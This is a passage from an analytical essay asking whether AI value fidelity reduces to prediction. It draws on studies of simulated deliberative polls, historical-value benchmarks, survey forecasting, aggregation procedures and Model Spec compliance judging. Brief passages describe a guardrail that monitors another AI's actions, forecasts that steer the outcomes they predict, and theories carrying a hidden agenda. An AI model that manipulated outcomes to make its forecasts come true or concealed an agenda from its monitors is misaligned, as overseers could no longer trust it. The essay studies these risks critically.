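Evans and colleagues had hoped that quick answers could replace most of the slow ones. When they hid about 97% of the slow answers in the estimation data from the algorithms, the lowest error rose only from 0.098 to 0.112. This small increase is weak support for their hope because the slow answers were too similar to the quick ones, which was one reason they judged their data inadequate. Slow answers were more accurate, though by less than the researchers had hoped.

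Another problem was that half the participants answered five questions or fewer of each kind, so the researchers couldn't distinguish lasting differences between people from noise. The dataset also had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn much from the wording. The best algorithm ignored both the wording and the person and relied on other answers to the same question, so it could not have predicted a judgment on a question nobody had answered. Current language models would make much better use of the wording, but they would still need data in which slow answers differ from quick ones.

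The questions were also about facts. The researchers started a third task that was closer to values, which asked scientists how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but they didn't get enough data from volunteers. They recommended using tasks that need more thinking and research, and collecting more answers from each person.

### Simulated citizens

Political scientists already have records of people deliberating about public policy. In a *deliberative poll*, a method James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the survey again. The second survey measures the participants' views after days of deliberation.

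Two studies from September 2026 tested whether language models could reproduce such results. Both told a model to answer as a particular kind of citizen and compared the simulated citizens with real ones.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, which brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. Their models played people with the same age, party, income and ten other characteristics, and answered questions on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after reading the briefings. Five of the questions measured hostility towards the other party. Real participants became slightly less hostile. The last column below shows how far each simulation was from the real change:

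| Source | Change in hostility | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| A forecast of no change | 0 | 0.21 |

A forecast of no change would have beaten all five models. DeepSeek V3 came close to matching that forecast only because its simulated citizens barely changed their views. GPT-5.1 predicted the wrong direction of change for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

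The researchers also replaced the political briefings with articles on subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. Simulated citizens played by GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change among real citizens, although they had learned nothing about politics. Some of the change in attitude in these simulations evidently has little to do with weighing arguments.

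The comparison isn't quite even, because the real participants also met and talked to one another, while the simulated ones mostly just read. When Wali and Tayyab added discussion, GPT-5.1's error shrank, with hostility rising by only 0.17, but Gemini's exaggeration grew from about 6.5 times the real change to 18 times. The comparison also uses older models.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used newer models, including GPT-6-sol. They created 640 simulated South Koreans and first asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. Where the surveys found that one group supported a policy more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, in the opposite direction in 51, and not at all in 10, which is no better than chance. None of the other five models did much better, with 29 to 51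 matches. The simulated citizens were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two simulated citizens of the same sex, region, age group and education level picked the same pair of options nearly half the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six for three rounds. Speakers replied to one another respectfully, and between 35% and 50% changed their position. But when the researchers repeated the exercise with each speaker seeing only its own contributions, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as before for five of the six models, so most of the apparent persuasion didn't depend on other speakers' arguments. A one-line reminder of their starting position sharply reduced the number of speakers who changed their minds.

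Jang and colleagues finally tried to reproduce a real deliberative poll from 2017, on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They based 498 simulated participants on real people's records from the first survey. Among participants who chose a side, the share in favour of resuming was:

| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
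| After the information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for stopping construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. A forecast of no change from the first survey would have missed the final result by only 2.2 points.

Also, when asked directly, without playing a citizen, all six models correctly reported that the real panel had recommended resuming. The poll was therefore not strictly held-out data, but giving the reactors a fictional name hardly changed how closely the simulations matched the panel. In another test, the researchers gave each simulated participant an argument against its current position. When they labelled the argument as the participant's own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% switched sides. When they attributed it to another participant, fewer switched than when it had no label.

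These results count against simulated discussion as a way to predict considered judgments. A model could instead directly forecast the share of a panel that will favour each side, with a probability for each possible result. Neither study scored such forecasts.

Language models have done better with short interventions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. But predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. A model that multiplied every real effect by five would have a correlation of 1, yet it would poorly predict how far deliberation moves people, which several of the simulated citizens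 got wrong.

Average opinion also hides many changes in individual opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, one of them covering 32 countries. Participants answered a survey before and after deliberating, while a control group in each poll answered both surveys without reading or discussing anything. The study ranked people by how strongly they agreed with each proposal in each survey. These rankings changed more among people who deliberated than in the control group on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Opinions in the control groups moved closer together, so part of any change between two surveys may come from asking people twice. Among people who deliberated, opinions converged on some questions and diverged on others.

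A predictor could therefore get a panel's average right and still be wrong about many of its members. To test predictions of individuals' considered judgments, researchers need each person's answers from both surveys. The Korean committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals.

### Deliberation as a standard

A deliberative poll can serve as a standard only if there are reasons to prefer its second survey to its first. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, offer three. People who disagree about a policy can still agree that the process is fair, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinions should move. Participants hear from experts and from people they disagree with, so changes in their views partly reflect what they have learned. And people mostly change their minds because they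 see reasons they endorse, which respects their autonomy.

The researchers used this standard to judge chatbots' influence on real people. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss one of 12 topics with one of six language models, and measured their opinions on related proposals before and after. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. A control group talked to the chatbots about travel.

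Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, both on political questions (p = 0.02) and on questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern, so the content of the discussion seems to have mattered. But the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which shrank by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the polls, was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations. The researchers suggest that chatbots may flatter users more than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

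This test shows whether ten minutes with a chatbot changes people's views in roughly the way days of deliberation changed other people's, which is different from testing whether it can predict considered judgments. A chatbot could pass without being able to predict anyone's judgment, and one that predicts accurately could use that knowledge to move people toward other views.

The researchers give the polls limited authority and advise against training models to match them, for several reasons. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefings, and no choice is completely neutral. The case for deliberation draws on Western liberal traditions that not everyone shares. Results also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out topics such as immigration. A chatbot might sometimes have a better influence than a poll, by giving people a relevant fact that the briefings missed.

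That last point matters most for value fidelity. If a panel's briefings left out the drug interaction, a system that predicted the panel's verdict perfectly could be predicting a mistake. The order of the materials may also matter, as it did for Nora. Poll organisers could measure order effects by giving random halves of the panel the same materials in different orders. If the halves disagreed, a system could still predict each half's verdict, but there would be no single considered verdict for it to match.

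Of these tests, a deliberative poll comes closest to an idealized judgment, but its participants deliberate for only a few days, with limited facts and whoever is seated with them. Nobody knows how much their views would change with unlimited time and every relevant fact.

### Nine centuries of text

Societies also change their minds over longer periods. Most people now condemn slavery, which many earlier societies accepted, and this change might be the result of a long deliberation. If so, later values could serve as held-out data for predictions made from earlier ones.

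Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *ProgressGym*. They trained a pair of language models on texts from each century, from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of that century. They then measured each model's values as a profile of 19 numbers, using questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews. In the prediction task, an algorithm receives the models' preferences one century at a time and must produce a system whose profile resembles the profiles of later centuries' models.

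The score gives later centuries more weight. It adds up, for each century, the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one. With three centuries, a system that matches the third perfectly scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, however little it resembles the others. A system that matches the first perfectly and has a similarity of 0.5 to the other two scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

The researchers call this a measure of progress and say they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. But the score measures progress only if later values are better. If a society had become crueller over those three centuries, the highest score would go to the system that shared its cruelty. A neutral forecasting test would reward predicting a decline as much as predicting an improvement, and would leave people to decide which was which.

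The later centuries also weren't really held out, because the researchers made all the historical models by further training Llama 3, which had already been trained on huge amounts of modern text. The 13th-century model had therefore been exposed to 21st-century values, and an algorithm learning from it could pick up traces of the future it was supposed to predict. The researchers acknowledge that the models seem limited in how well they reflect historical trends, and that the texts, nearly all of which are in English, have little cultural diversity.

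The results are hard to interpret. With one training method, an algorithm that fitted each century's preferences as they arrived, without forecasting, had the best score, 31.7. The best attempt to extrapolate from earlier centuries scored 31.3. With another training method, extrapolation scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. Qiu and colleagues describe these findings as exploratory.

Even a perfect version of this test would measure something other than idealized judgment. Nineteenth-century views came from new people with different schooling, laws and economic interests, not from 18th-century people who had thought for another hundred years. A medieval monk who had learned everything the Victorians knew might have agreed with them about slavery, or he might have reached a different view.

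### A survey that changed direction

Surveys record what living people say, so they don't need stand-ins. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) proposes treating alignment partly as a forecasting problem and tests the idea on the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972.

In one test, a model whose training ended in September 2021 received figures up to 2010 and predicted 16 attitudes in 2024. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. But its training data may have covered most of those 14 years. In a stricter test, GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, predicted results from 2024.

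GPT-4o predicted that 69% of Americans would say in 2024 that same-sex relations are not wrong at all, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 55%. The share had risen from 11% in 1973 to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021, so a forecast of no change since 2021 would have had about half the error. GPT-4o's forecast of support for legalising marijuana was closer, at 73% against an actual 68%, but the result again fell outside its 90% interval.

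Support for abortion rights rose from 56% to 60% between 2021 and 2024, but acceptance of same-sex relations fell. It fell in every age group, including by ten points among people under 30, so deaths and young people coming of age don't fully explain the decline. The model's 80% intervals were too narrow, containing the 2024 result only 59% of the time across 17 attitudes.

Ghenis argues that the reversal may be temporary. The survey had moved partly online, where people may answer sensitive questions more candidly, and 2024 was a heated election year. The three-year dip is also small compared with the rise of almost five decades before it. Ghenis thinks the important question for alignment is what people would value after extended reflection in a world without scarcity, and that the long rise is better evidence about that than the recent fall.

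The explanation of the dip is plausible, but the change of target is a problem for the test because no survey can observe people's values after extended reflection in a world without scarcity. If a continued rise would have supported the forecast and a fall counts as noise, then no result in 2024 could have counted against it. Income offers some indirect evidence: 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest. But richer people also differ in education and where they live, and Ghenis grants that the figures don't show that money changes values. The paper also says that forecasting future values gives nobody the authority to impose them.

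Ordinary forecasts can still be tested if forecasters state the date and the question in advance. GPT-4o forecasts that in 2030, 66% of Americans will say same-sex relations are not wrong at all. The forecast has an 80% interval of 57% to 75%, which was widened because of the 2024 errors.

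## Does fidelity to values reduce to prediction, and what would be lost?

Researchers can score a forecast of a panel's verdict after days of discussion in the same way as a forecast of a patient's recovery. One might conclude that value fidelity was a matter of prediction all along, and that tests based on clicks failed only because clicks were the wrong thing to predict. The argument goes like this:

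1. People's values are facts about them.
2. Some procedure that we can specify would reveal those facts.
3. A proper score on the procedure's results is best for whoever predicts them correctly.
4. So value fidelity is a predictive target, something that later observations can reveal.

The conclusion is a little too strong even if the premises are true. Value fidelity also covers the values a system acts on, and a system can model people's preferences accurately without serving them, as the simulated video service did. At most, then, the argument shows that developers can use prediction to test whether a system models people's values accurately, which would still be a big step forward.

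### Is what people endorse good?

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued against defining "good". If "good" meant "what people would endorse after reflection", then asking "People would endorse this after reflection, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But a patient could sensibly ask whether a panel was right to approve the back-pain answer that recommends ibuprofen. Moore concluded that goodness is not the same thing as any natural property, meaning roughly the kind that scientists can study.

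If Moore is right, researchers could learn every fact about what people endorse and still not know what is good. Many philosophers who think goodness is a natural property reply that his test only detects differences in meaning. People talked about water long before anyone knew it was H₂O, and they could sensibly have asked whether it was. In the same way, goodness might turn out to be what people would endorse under the right conditions, even though "good" doesn't mean that.

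This reply defeats Moore's argument as a proof, but it doesn't establish that goodness and endorsement are the same. Chemists could analyse samples that everyone already accepted as water. To make a similar discovery about goodness, researchers would need cases that everyone accepts as good, whatever a panel says about them. Healthy kidneys may be one, but such cases are far rarer on the questions people argue about, like whether to comfort a dying patient with a lie.

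Others accept Moore's point and say that alignment needs only people's values. A hospital wants its chatbot to serve its patients and staff, and it can leave it to philosophers to decide whether their values are correct. This view fits the definition of value fidelity and saves the first premise from Moore's objection. The drawback is that a system built in a slave-owning society could be perfectly faithful to the slave owners' values. It would be much less faithful if the enslaved people's values counted too, but whether they count is not a psychological fact about anyone.

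Another worry about the first premise is that some values may not exist until somebody has to decide. Fortune (2021) gives the example of shoppers who don't know how much extra they would pay for a slightly more attractive toaster. They work it out while deciding, partly from reviews and recommendations they haven't seen before. One can reply that there is still a fact about what a shopper would decide after reading a particular set of reviews, but then somebody has to choose which reviews the shopper reads.

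### Three procedures, three winners

Choosing a procedure also means choosing who takes part and how much each person counts. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare several ways of finding out what a group wants. Pollsters assume that a small random sample can represent everybody. Deliberative polls are meant to show what the public would think if people had a better chance to consider the issue. Pol.is, an online discussion platform, is designed to find statements that people endorse even though they otherwise disagree. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will has no form independent of such procedures, only "reasonable representations" that can be better or worse.

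Suppose Nora's hospital asks 100 people which policies they could accept for a chatbot that talks to dying patients. Thirty of them have nursed a dying relative and seventy have not:

| Policy | Accepted by the 70 | Accepted by the 30 | Accepted by all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell the truth | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Tell the truth only if the patient insists | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Comfort the patient, even with a lie | 10% | 90% | 34% |

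If everyone counts equally, the hospital should always tell the truth. If it wants the policy with the most support in whichever group favours it less, it should tell the truth only to patients who insist. If it trusts people with experience of nursing the dying, it should allow the lie. A system could predict all these figures perfectly and get the best possible score, but the hospital still wouldn't know which policy to choose.

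If people voted on the procedure, the hospital would need a voting rule for that vote too, and people can use a rule to adopt that same rule. For example, the seventy could adopt simple majority voting by a simple majority vote, while a rule that required support from both groups might lead to a different choice.

A better reply is that different procedures often give the same answer. Almost any panel, whether of lay people, nurses or both, would reject ibuprofen for the patient with back pain once it learned about the drug interaction. Developers could use several defensible procedures to answer the same question and rely on the answer only where the procedures agree. They would still have to decide which procedures are defensible, but ruling out a panel of ibuprofen manufacturers is easier than finding the best panel.

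The second premise is therefore plausible for some questions, provided the procedure gives a definite result and the answers reveal values rather than shared mistakes. It fails for questions like the hospital's, where reasonable procedures give different answers.

### How a good score can mislead

The third premise is true of a perfect forecaster whose forecasts have no influence on the outcome. Developers usually have to choose between imperfect systems, and an average score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose two systems predict a panel's verdicts on 10,000 medical questions, ten of which involve a potentially fatal combination of drugs:

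| System | Probability given to the panel's verdict on 9,990 ordinary questions | Probability given to its verdict on 10 grave questions | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 99% | −0.223 |
| B | 82% | 1% | −0.203 |

System B scores better because it gains a little on each of the 9,990 ordinary questions, even though it assigns almost all probability to the wrong verdict in each of the ten grave cases.

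Developers can fix this by giving grave questions more weight. System A comes out ahead once each grave question counts for more than about 5.4 ordinary ones. The weighted score is still proper, as long as each question's weight doesn't depend on the forecast or the verdict.

Weighting by verdict would spoil it. Suppose a verdict of "dangerous" counts ten times as much as a verdict of "safe". If the panel's real probability of saying "dangerous" is p, a forecaster who reports q has an expected score of:

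10p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 10p / (1 + 9p). When the real probability is 5%, the forecaster does best by reporting 34%.

A proper score can take account of severity, but somebody has to decide whether a grave error is five times as bad as an ordinary one or five thousand times. The developers could ask a panel, but they would have to choose the panel. They also can't give extra weight to a kind of failure nobody has thought of, or expect a few hundred expensive audits to find it.

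Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a chatbot tells people how much public support it expects for a policy, and some of them follow the crowd. If it forecasts no support, 30% of people support the policy. Each ten points added to the forecast raises support by five points. Only a forecast of 60% comes true, but it doesn't get the best score:

| Forecast | Actual support | Average log score |
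|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 82% | 71% | −0.638 |

The higher forecast is wrong by 11 points but scores better, because it makes opinion more one-sided and so easier to predict. The proof that honesty gives the best log score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the real probability. Here it does, so the log score is no longer proper. Bengio and colleagues also consider cases in which several forecasts would each come true if announced. Even a system built only to predict could then, in effect, choose which of them happens.

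The Scientist AI proposal includes two protections. The AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so training could not reward it for making the world more predictable. Users could also ask for the probability of an event assuming that the answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. Testers can similarly keep a forecast sealed until the panel has given its verdict.

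Sealing the forecast works well for a single test, but it doesn't help if the panel's members have already spent years talking to the system, which may have changed what they value. We could ask what they would have valued if the system had never existed, but nobody can observe that. Researchers could keep a randomly chosen group away from the system and compare its judgments with those of people who use it, though this gets harder as more people use the system. If the groups differed, researchers would still have to decide which group's judgments to use. The group kept away from the system is not automatically the better judge, because the system may have taught the other group something true.

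### Is choosing a procedure like choosing a prior?

The best reply in defense of reduction is that Bayesians make a similar choice. A posterior depends on a prior, and the data can't show that the prior is correct. If posterior fidelity is still a legitimate target when the prior is stipulated, then a stipulated procedure shouldn't be a problem for value fidelity.

Choosing a prior and choosing a panel each turn a vague question into one with a definite answer, and reasonable people can choose differently. A system can also hit either target and still be wrong about the world if the prior was bad, or about what people value if the panel was badly chosen.

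The important difference is that more evidence can overcome a disagreement about priors, but it may not resolve a disagreement about how to count survey responses. Suppose a theory takes ten more bits to write down than its rival, so its prior is 1,024 times smaller. If each new patient's outcome is on average 1.5 times as probable under the longer theory, that theory becomes the more probable one after 18 patients. Two statisticians with different priors can agree in advance to use the next hundred patients' outcomes to choose between the theories. If the hospital surveyed a million people instead of 100, it would get more precise percentages for each policy, but the three ways of counting could still produce three different winners.

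This contrast has exceptions, because a prior's influence doesn't always fade as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues worry about theories that explain the data but also contain a hidden agenda. They argue that the prior makes these theories unlikely, because the extra instructions make them longer, and expect such theories to predict real data less well. But if a theory with a hidden agenda made the same predictions as an honest one in every situation observed so far, the relative probability of the two theories would depend entirely on the prior. A Bayesian's stipulation about rare catastrophes, which matter most for safety, may therefore be as hard to correct as the hospital's.

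Evidence can also count against a procedure. Researchers might discover that participants misunderstood the briefing, that the order of the speakers determined the result, or that most participants regretted their votes a month later. Each finding would be a good reason to change the procedure, but only because people already agree that a judgment shouldn't depend on misunderstandings or the order of speakers. The hospital couldn't use a similar finding to decide whether the thirty people who have nursed a dying relative should count for more.

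There is also a moral difference. Giving a theory a low prior doesn't wrong the theory, but people left off a panel that decides their own care can reasonably complain, even if including them wouldn't have changed the verdict.

The comparison with priors shows that a target can be legitimate even though someone stipulated part of it. It doesn't show that a system that hits the target is faithful to people's values, just as matching a posterior doesn't make someone right about the world. Bayesians can partly check whether they are right about the world by comparing their predictions with what happens. But once a system has matched the panel's verdict, there is no further observation that everyone would agree shows whether the panel got people's values right.

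### Where values enter a guardrail

Perhaps developers could avoid the problem by building a system that only predicts and never tries to learn the right values. Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, which checks another AI's proposed action before it takes effect. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a written safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

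Suppose the rule is "Do not harm the patient", and a chatbot at Nora's hospital is about to answer a dying man who has asked if he will recover. The guardrail considers three readings of "harm":

| Reading of "harm" | Probability that this is the right reading | Chance that a comforting lie violates it | Chance that the blunt truth violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 60% | 1% | 1% |
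| Serious distress | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Deception | 10% | 99% | 0% |

One way to combine these figures is to average over the readings. The lie then has a 12% probability of causing harm (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.99), and the truth 18.6%. With a threshold of 15%, the guardrail allows the lie and blocks the truth.

Under the proposal's more cautious rule, an action counts as risky if it is likely to violate any plausible reading. If all three readings are plausible, the lie has at least a 99% probability of violating one and the truth has at least 60%. At a 70% threshold, the guardrail would block the lie and could allow the truth, while at 15% it would block both. If the hospital dismissed a reading as implausible because its probability was only 10%, the lie would count as much safer than the truth.

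These reversals come from choices about how to combine the readings, which ones to include and where to put the threshold. The system's predictions about what will happen to the patient don't change in any of them.

The probabilities in the second column are also hard to interpret. They might describe what the rule's writers meant, which is a factual question. Testers could ask them, although the writers may never have thought about comforting lies. If the probabilities describe what harm really is, no later observation will reveal the answer.

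The threshold depends on values even when everyone agrees about what harm means. Let H be the cost of allowing a harmful action and R the cost of blocking a harmless one. If the probability of harm is p, allowing the action has an expected cost of pH and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. The guardrail should therefore block the action when:

p > R / (R + H)

The threshold for refusing is 10% if the harm is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad. Better forecasts improve the estimate of p, the probability of harm, but they don't determine how bad the harm is compared with a needless refusal.

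A very low threshold isn't a safe default either. Most useful medical advice violates some reading of "harm", and a chatbot that refuses to give it will leave patients worse off. Bengio and colleagues suggest the guardrail could refer difficult cases to people. This is sensible for the dying man, as long as somebody is available to talk to him.

Bengio and colleagues leave the level of acceptable risk to people, and they don't claim that prediction replaces these choices. The advantage of their design is that it separates prediction from value judgments. Researchers can test forecasts of injury or distress against what happens to patients, while the public or its representatives argue about how to define harm and how much risk to accept. A reward model combines the prediction and the value judgment in a single number, which makes it harder to tell which one was wrong.

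### Who judges compliance with a written standard?

A developer could instead write down how the system should behave and measure how well it complies. OpenAI does this with its public Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision on October 29, 2026. The company said that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

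OpenAI's revised Model Spec has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers can direct how their applications behave. Users can direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

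A written standard is an attractive target because anyone can read it and its text doesn't change with a panel's mood. But somebody still has to decide whether a particular answer complies. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured compliance in March 2026, before the revision, using 596 short conversations, each with a rubric that explained what compliance would mean. In one, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku and the user asks for three, so the model complies if it writes one.

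The judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, received the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and gave a score from 1 to 7. The researchers took the median of five scores and counted a 6 or 7 as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the judge. It may have come first because it was a good model, but a judge could also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

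Researchers still reviewed every rubric, and people labelled sample answers as compliant or not. When the judge disagreed with a label, the researchers rechecked the case, allowing that the person might have been wrong. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because the percentages don't weight conversations by importance or by how often similar ones occur. A model could therefore raise its overall percentage by improving on haikus while getting worse at handling something dangerous.

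Different judges can reach different verdicts from the same text. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge 5,000 answers against an earlier version of the Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. In one case, the judges disagreed over whether an answer that deliberately left out relevant information was still factual. These are older models, and the answers came from a stress test, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

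*SpecEval* (2025) found that judges can also follow a rule's exact wording too closely and mark down answers that respect its spirit. For example, an earlier version of OpenAI's Spec said that a refusal should typically be one sentence long, with a brief apology. Anthropic's models scored badly on this rule because their refusals were often long, even though they complied better with the Spec overall.

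More capable judges may interpret the text more consistently, but consistency won't settle every dispute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges this: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict. He criticizes many of the new examples as no help with hard cases, because several considerations in them already point to the same answer. The dying man's question is a hard case, since honesty and care may require different answers.

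OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases because its authors can't foresee them all. A developer can make these rulings a prediction target by naming a judge and training a system to predict how the judge will rule. But choosing the judge is much like choosing the panel at the hospital. If the judge is a model that the developer also trained, the two systems may share a misunderstanding that won't show up in the compliance score.

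Outside judges can help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement, announced in November 2026, under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds that the company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which people look for failures. These methods can uncover behaviour that the tests on short conversations would miss, but they don't establish whether OpenAI chose the right standard.

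Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a company can't make such a standard legitimate alone. He was discussing Anthropic's constitution for its models, but OpenAI also writes and approves its own Spec, though its employees can propose changes and it collects public feedback. Abiri wants citizens to draft the principles through hearings and assemblies, and his plan includes AI courts. This would give the public a say in the standard and in how it is applied. Because the citizens would be deciding what the standard should be, there would still be no existing fact about it to predict.

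### Gains and losses from reduction

If developers treated value fidelity as prediction, they would keep several useful things. They could score systems on unseen cases and reject those that misunderstand people. They would have to say exactly whose judgments they were predicting, and under what conditions. They could also forecast how opinions would divide instead of reporting only the majority view. But they would lose at least four things:

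1. *Correction of the judges.* If nobody tells a panel about the drug interaction, the best score goes to a system that predicts the panel's mistake. Developers can appeal to a second panel with more information, but the same problem arises if the second panel is also mistaken. If fidelity just means predicting the final panel, nobody can say that the final panel was unfaithful to people's values. Yet its own members might say exactly that a year later.

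2. *Reasons.* One system may predict that a panel will reject ibuprofen because it understands the danger to the kidneys. Another may have learned that panels tend to prefer cautious answers. They get the same score until a case comes up in which the cautious-sounding answer is the dangerous one. Testers could ask for predictions of the panel's reasons too, but a forecast of someone's reasons is different from a justification. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law as a prediction of what courts will do. This is useful to a client who wants to stay out of trouble. But as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later objected, it doesn't help a judge, who has to decide what the law requires and isn't trying to guess her own verdict. A patient who asks why the chatbot refused to help her is likewise owed more than the news that 94% of a panel would have refused.

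3. *Minority claims.* Suppose five people on a panel of 100 object to comforting lies because their religion requires them to prepare for death. A system that predicts a split of 95 to 5 has represented them accurately. But the strength of their claim doesn't depend on there being only five of them, and the hospital could respect it by telling the truth to any patient who asks for this in advance. A vote between two policies wouldn't reveal that option. The five would need a chance to explain their objection, and the other 95 would need a reason to listen.

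4. *Room to revise the procedure.* Revel and Pénigaud recall a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. Even if Multivac always picked the candidate who would have won an election, people would lose the campaign in which they might have changed their minds, and the chance to demand a different kind of election. Revel and Pénigaud want people to use AI summaries of public opinion as a compass, and they warn against making them binding. Random audits would keep some real deliberation going, but only under the existing rules. If the thirty people at Nora's hospital who have nursed a dying relative think they should count for more, they have to persuade the others to change the rules. Until they succeed, a system that predicts the results of the old procedure will keep getting the best score.

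OpenAI's revised Spec guards against part of this loss for individual users. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that she may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its forecast of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. She may agree that she will probably regret the email and send it anyway.
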